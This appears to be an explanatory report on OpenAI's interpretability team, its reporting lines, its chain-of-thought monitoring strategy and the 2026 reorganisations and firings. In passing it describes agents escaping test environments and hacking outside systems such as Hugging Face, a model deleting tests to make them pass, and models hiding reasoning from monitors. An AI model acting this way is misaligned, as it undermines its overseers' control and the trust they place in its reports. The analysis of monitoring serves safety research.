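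Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher may know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a plan or a lie. The 90% figure is also uncertain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the result depends on how much weak activity to include and what counts as "one thing". The InceptionV1 experiments are stronger evidence because changing the network's design, with its size and data fixed, produced a very different result. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, which is much simpler to explain than why an AI agent broke into another company's computers.

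### Was the team too small?

The most obvious explanation is that a team of about eight couldn't keep up, so OpenAI looked for outside help. The timing fits, since the team had lost Mossing by May 2026 and the company urgently needed explanations for what its models had done a few months later. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which suggests that they wanted more help than their colleagues could give them.

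The price suggests otherwise, though. At the top of the advertised pay range, $5 billion would pay for more than 10,000 years of a researcher's work. Staff at AI companies also receive shares, so the real number is lower, but OpenAI could still have enlarged its own team many times over for far less. It must have wanted something it couldn't get quickly by hiring, perhaps Goodfire's software, a group of specialists who already worked well together, or Cammarata's ideas.

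The November agreement alone doesn't show a shortage either. OpenAI brought in METR to look for misaligned behaviour and test OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI has far more people for that work than for interpretability. The programme also followed Altman's public promise to let in independent evaluators, which he made after Anthropic made a similar one. OpenAI would probably have invited some outside groups whatever the size of its interpretability team.

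The events of 2026 are good evidence that demand for interpretability grew faster than OpenAI's own team could meet it. They are much weaker evidence that the team was too small before the summer, when its main job was research and few people expected it to explain a security breach at short notice. Internal requests that the team had to turn away in 2025 would be better evidence that it was too small then, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

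## Where does the team sit in OpenAI, and to whom does it report?

It is unclear whom OpenAI's interpretability team reports to. Since July 2026, the most likely reporting line has been through Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The claim that the team reports to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, is unconfirmed, but he helps set the direction of OpenAI's research as a whole and has firm views on how people should try to understand AI models.

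### After Superalignment

OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Pachocki had been director of research and had led the development of GPT-4. Sutskever had also co-led Superalignment, but OpenAI did not name any teams under Pachocki in the announcement, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was the alignment lead that summer.

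Schulman left for Anthropic soon afterwards, in August 2024. He said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). It is unclear who immediately succeeded him, but by July 2026 Glaese had the title of head of alignment.

It is harder to tell where the interpretability researchers sat in this period and to whom they reported. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting the sparse autoencoder project after Leike and Sutskever left, but that acknowledgment covers only one paper and doesn't show that he managed the researchers.

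The interpretability team was probably not part of the mission alignment team, which OpenAI set up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes that group as Superalignment's successor, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that very capable AI benefits everyone. The group had only seven employees when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, and no known interpretability researcher has a documented connection to it.

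### Five kinds of safety team

Interpretability is not on the fullest public list of OpenAI's safety groups, which comes from Kolter's 2026 testimony, as reported in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*.

| Group | Its work, according to Kolter | Known link to interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Its head from 2024 to 2026, Johannes Heidecke, was an author of the persona paper of June 2025 |
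| Preparedness | OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks | None |
| Alignment | Training models to act in line with human values | An earlier Alignment team included the interpretability researchers in 2023 |
| Model policy | The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave | None |
| Other teams | Investigations | None |

Kolter also said that other teams now do some of the research that Superalignment used to do. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, since several of the same people kept publishing on it, but the account of his testimony doesn't specify which research or teams he meant.

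Of the groups on the list, only Alignment and Safety Systems could plausibly include the interpretability team, and the evidence for each is thin. The link to Alignment dates from before Superalignment existed. Heidecke's name on the persona paper could mean only that his staff also worked on it, because the paper thanks the interpretability team and the model safety research team separately. The interpretability team may also sit elsewhere in the research division. Kolter was describing people who work on safety, and he may not have thought he needed to list a research team.

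### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July 2026 Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke was leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since Lilian Weng left in 2024. Zeff wrote that Chen had told staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical blog post by aidatumpoint, which fits her title and the fact that Chen announced the change.

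In the passages Wired published, Chen writes of "safety teams" and never mentions interpretability. What the memo meant for the team therefore depends on where it was before:

- If it was part of Alignment, it was already under Glaese and little changed.
- If it was part of Safety Systems, its line had run through Heidecke and now ran through Jain to Glaese.
- If it was somewhere else in research, the memo may not have affected it at all.

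Glaese is above the team in two of these cases, which is the main reason to think it reports through her. This is an inference from the structure, and a statement from OpenAI or a team member could prove it wrong.

The structure may have changed again within weeks. In August, Wired reported that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were being reorganized, shortly after those models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* calls the reorganization "messy" but doesn't say which teams moved or who ran them afterwards. If interpretability is part of Alignment, it could easily have been one of the teams that moved.

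Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff on other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes the division by subject. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Jain, "our head of safety".

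Interpretability is also missing from this list, but that means little, because the spokesperson was listing dangers and interpretability is a method. The statement is better evidence of Jain's position. In July she was the interim head of one group, and by mid-August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety and placing research leaders under her. An interpretability team that worked closely with those leaders might well report to her too.

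### Does the team answer to Pachocki?

The phrase could mean that Pachocki manages the team's leader directly, approving hires and reviewing the team's work. It could also mean that he decides which lines of research matter most to OpenAI, while someone else manages the team's leader.

The second is almost certainly true, for interpretability and for every other research team. In an article excerpted in OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, MIT Technology Review called Chen and Pachocki OpenAI's "twin heads of research" and wrote that they share the job of keeping the company ahead of its rivals. Pachocki gave a similar impression in an April 2026 podcast interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk. Asked how OpenAI balances short-term needs against distant research ideas, he said that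 he and "Mark" spend a lot of time on it.

Mossing's direct manager is unconfirmed. His MATS profile describes him as the team's leader but doesn't name his manager. In the July memo, Chen put the safety teams under Glaese, so Mossing is less likely to report directly to Pachocki if OpenAI counts interpretability as a safety team. It is also possible that he reported to Pachocki in 2025 and no longer does.

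Chen and Pachocki run research together, so a team could formally report up to Chen and still take its priorities from Pachocki. Someone at OpenAI might truthfully say that the team answers to either one.

### What Pachocki wants from interpretability

Pachocki's preferred way to understand a model is to read its chain of thought, the long passage of working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In an October 2025 talk, he described keeping the chain of thought faithful to the model's real reasoning as OpenAI's main interpretability strategy, according to Frontier Voices' *Interpretability*. He also called the approach "somewhat fragile". In November 2025 OpenAI counted reading the chain of thought as a form of interpretability, alongside mechanistic interpretability.

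The strategy depends on OpenAI not training the model's chain of thought directly. Suppose a model has to make a failing program pass its tests, and it writes in its chain of thought that the easiest way is to delete the tests. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this and flag it. If OpenAI punished the model for writing such things, the model might stop writing them and delete the tests anyway. So OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, which gives the model no direct reason to disguise it.

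This is why ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In the April interview Pachocki said that if users could see the chain of thought, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be polite and harmless, like everything else it releases. A second reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the text, but he said the first mattered more.

In the same interview he compared this with mechanistic interpretability. Nobody trains a model's internal activity to look a certain way to an inspector, so it too may reveal what the model is really doing. But the chain of thought is in English by default, so researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts in it. Pachocki thinks this advantage matters more as the concepts become more advanced. He also expected the method to improve with scale, because models that work for longer write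 down more of their reasoning.

Five months later he was less confident. In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) still calls reading the chain of thought OpenAI's "primary bet", but he writes that the company's tests show it can rely on the method less and less. He gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the line between trained and untrained text is blurring. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

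The third cause is the strongest reason for the interpretability team's kind of work. If a model can plan something harmful without writing anything, a monitor that reads its text will miss the plan, even if the text is honest. But the plan would still have to exist somewhere in the model's internal activity.

Pachocki sees value in combining the two approaches and wants to scale up the training of monitors with "direct access to network internals". The probes that Tillman and Mossing tested are an early and much simpler version of such monitors. But Pachocki's example is "confessions", a technique in which OpenAI trains a model to report whether it followed its instructions. Confessions involve neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders, so he may not have had the interpretability team mainly in mind.

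In April he said that the hardest long-term problem in alignment is which values a model falls back on in a situation unlike its training. He added that OpenAI was investing heavily in research on how this depends on the text the model first learned from. One answer, from the persona paper, is that a model trained on bad advice falls back on the values of villains it has read about.

Pachocki seems much less hopeful about Gao's aim of understanding a whole network. In the essay he compares the study of AI to neuroscience. He says researchers can learn about "little mechanisms" inside the system, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He wants warning of bad behaviour in the models OpenAI is training now, and Mossing's practical approach serves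 that aim better than a fully interpretable GPT-3 in a few years would.

### Safety inside research

Chen justified placing safety under research mostly by pointing to the pace of model development. He told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. In a statement to Wired, he said safety should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model shortly before release can ask for a delay or stronger guardrails, but it is too late to change how OpenAI trained the model.

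Critics reply that this makes the safety teams less independent. As The Next Web summarises the objection, a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. aidatumpoint argues that the structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. Chen is responsible for producing better models quickly, and the people who might tell him a model isn't ready now work for him.

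OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as the Wired story, while acknowledging that the model showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Little can be inferred from the launch about the new structure, because it came so close to the reorganisation and Heidecke hadn't yet left. The critics could still cite it as proof that safety findings don't stop releases.

The objection about leverage hardly applies to the interpretability team, which has no known say over releases to lose. Chen's argument applies fairly well. The persona research, for example, relied on access to GPT-4o's internal activity. A team inside research can get such access early and with little negotiation, whereas OpenAI decides case by case what to share with outside groups such as Goodfire.

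A research team needs independence for other reasons too, including access to computing power. Leike complained in 2024 about resources, not about a veto. Pachocki said in April that OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods that do most to make models more intelligent, even when the same power could speed up many smaller projects. He asks of each method whether OpenAI understands it, whether it will scale, and whether it is a one-off. Weight-sparse models would do poorly on the question of scale, because they take a lot of computing power to train.

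Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far people can trust their monitoring. If he is right, better interpretability would help OpenAI build stronger models, and a head of research would have a self-interested reason to fund it. But this protects the team only while whoever controls the computing power agrees with him.

Researchers also need to be able to report unwelcome results. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them is known to have belonged to the interpretability team, but Korbak and Balesni worked on the related problem of keeping chains of thought readable. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the decline that Pachocki describes in his essay. He and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

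OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and it denied punishing them for speaking out about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside group auditing the Hugging Face investigation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Jasmine Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email, which she says she did by accident, through access she had already asked IT to remove.

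In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed it to the three bodies that they say oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They thereby bypassed the reporting line through Glaese and Chen, but only after losing their jobs.

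They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. According to NPR, OpenAI said it hadn't abandoned its safety commitment. OpenAI also named METR as one of the outside assessors when it announced embedded assessments on 16 November. It is much harder to tell whether researchers still at OpenAI have become more cautious. The company hasn't published the specific reasons for the firings, so its staff have to guess which conversations with outsiders are safe.
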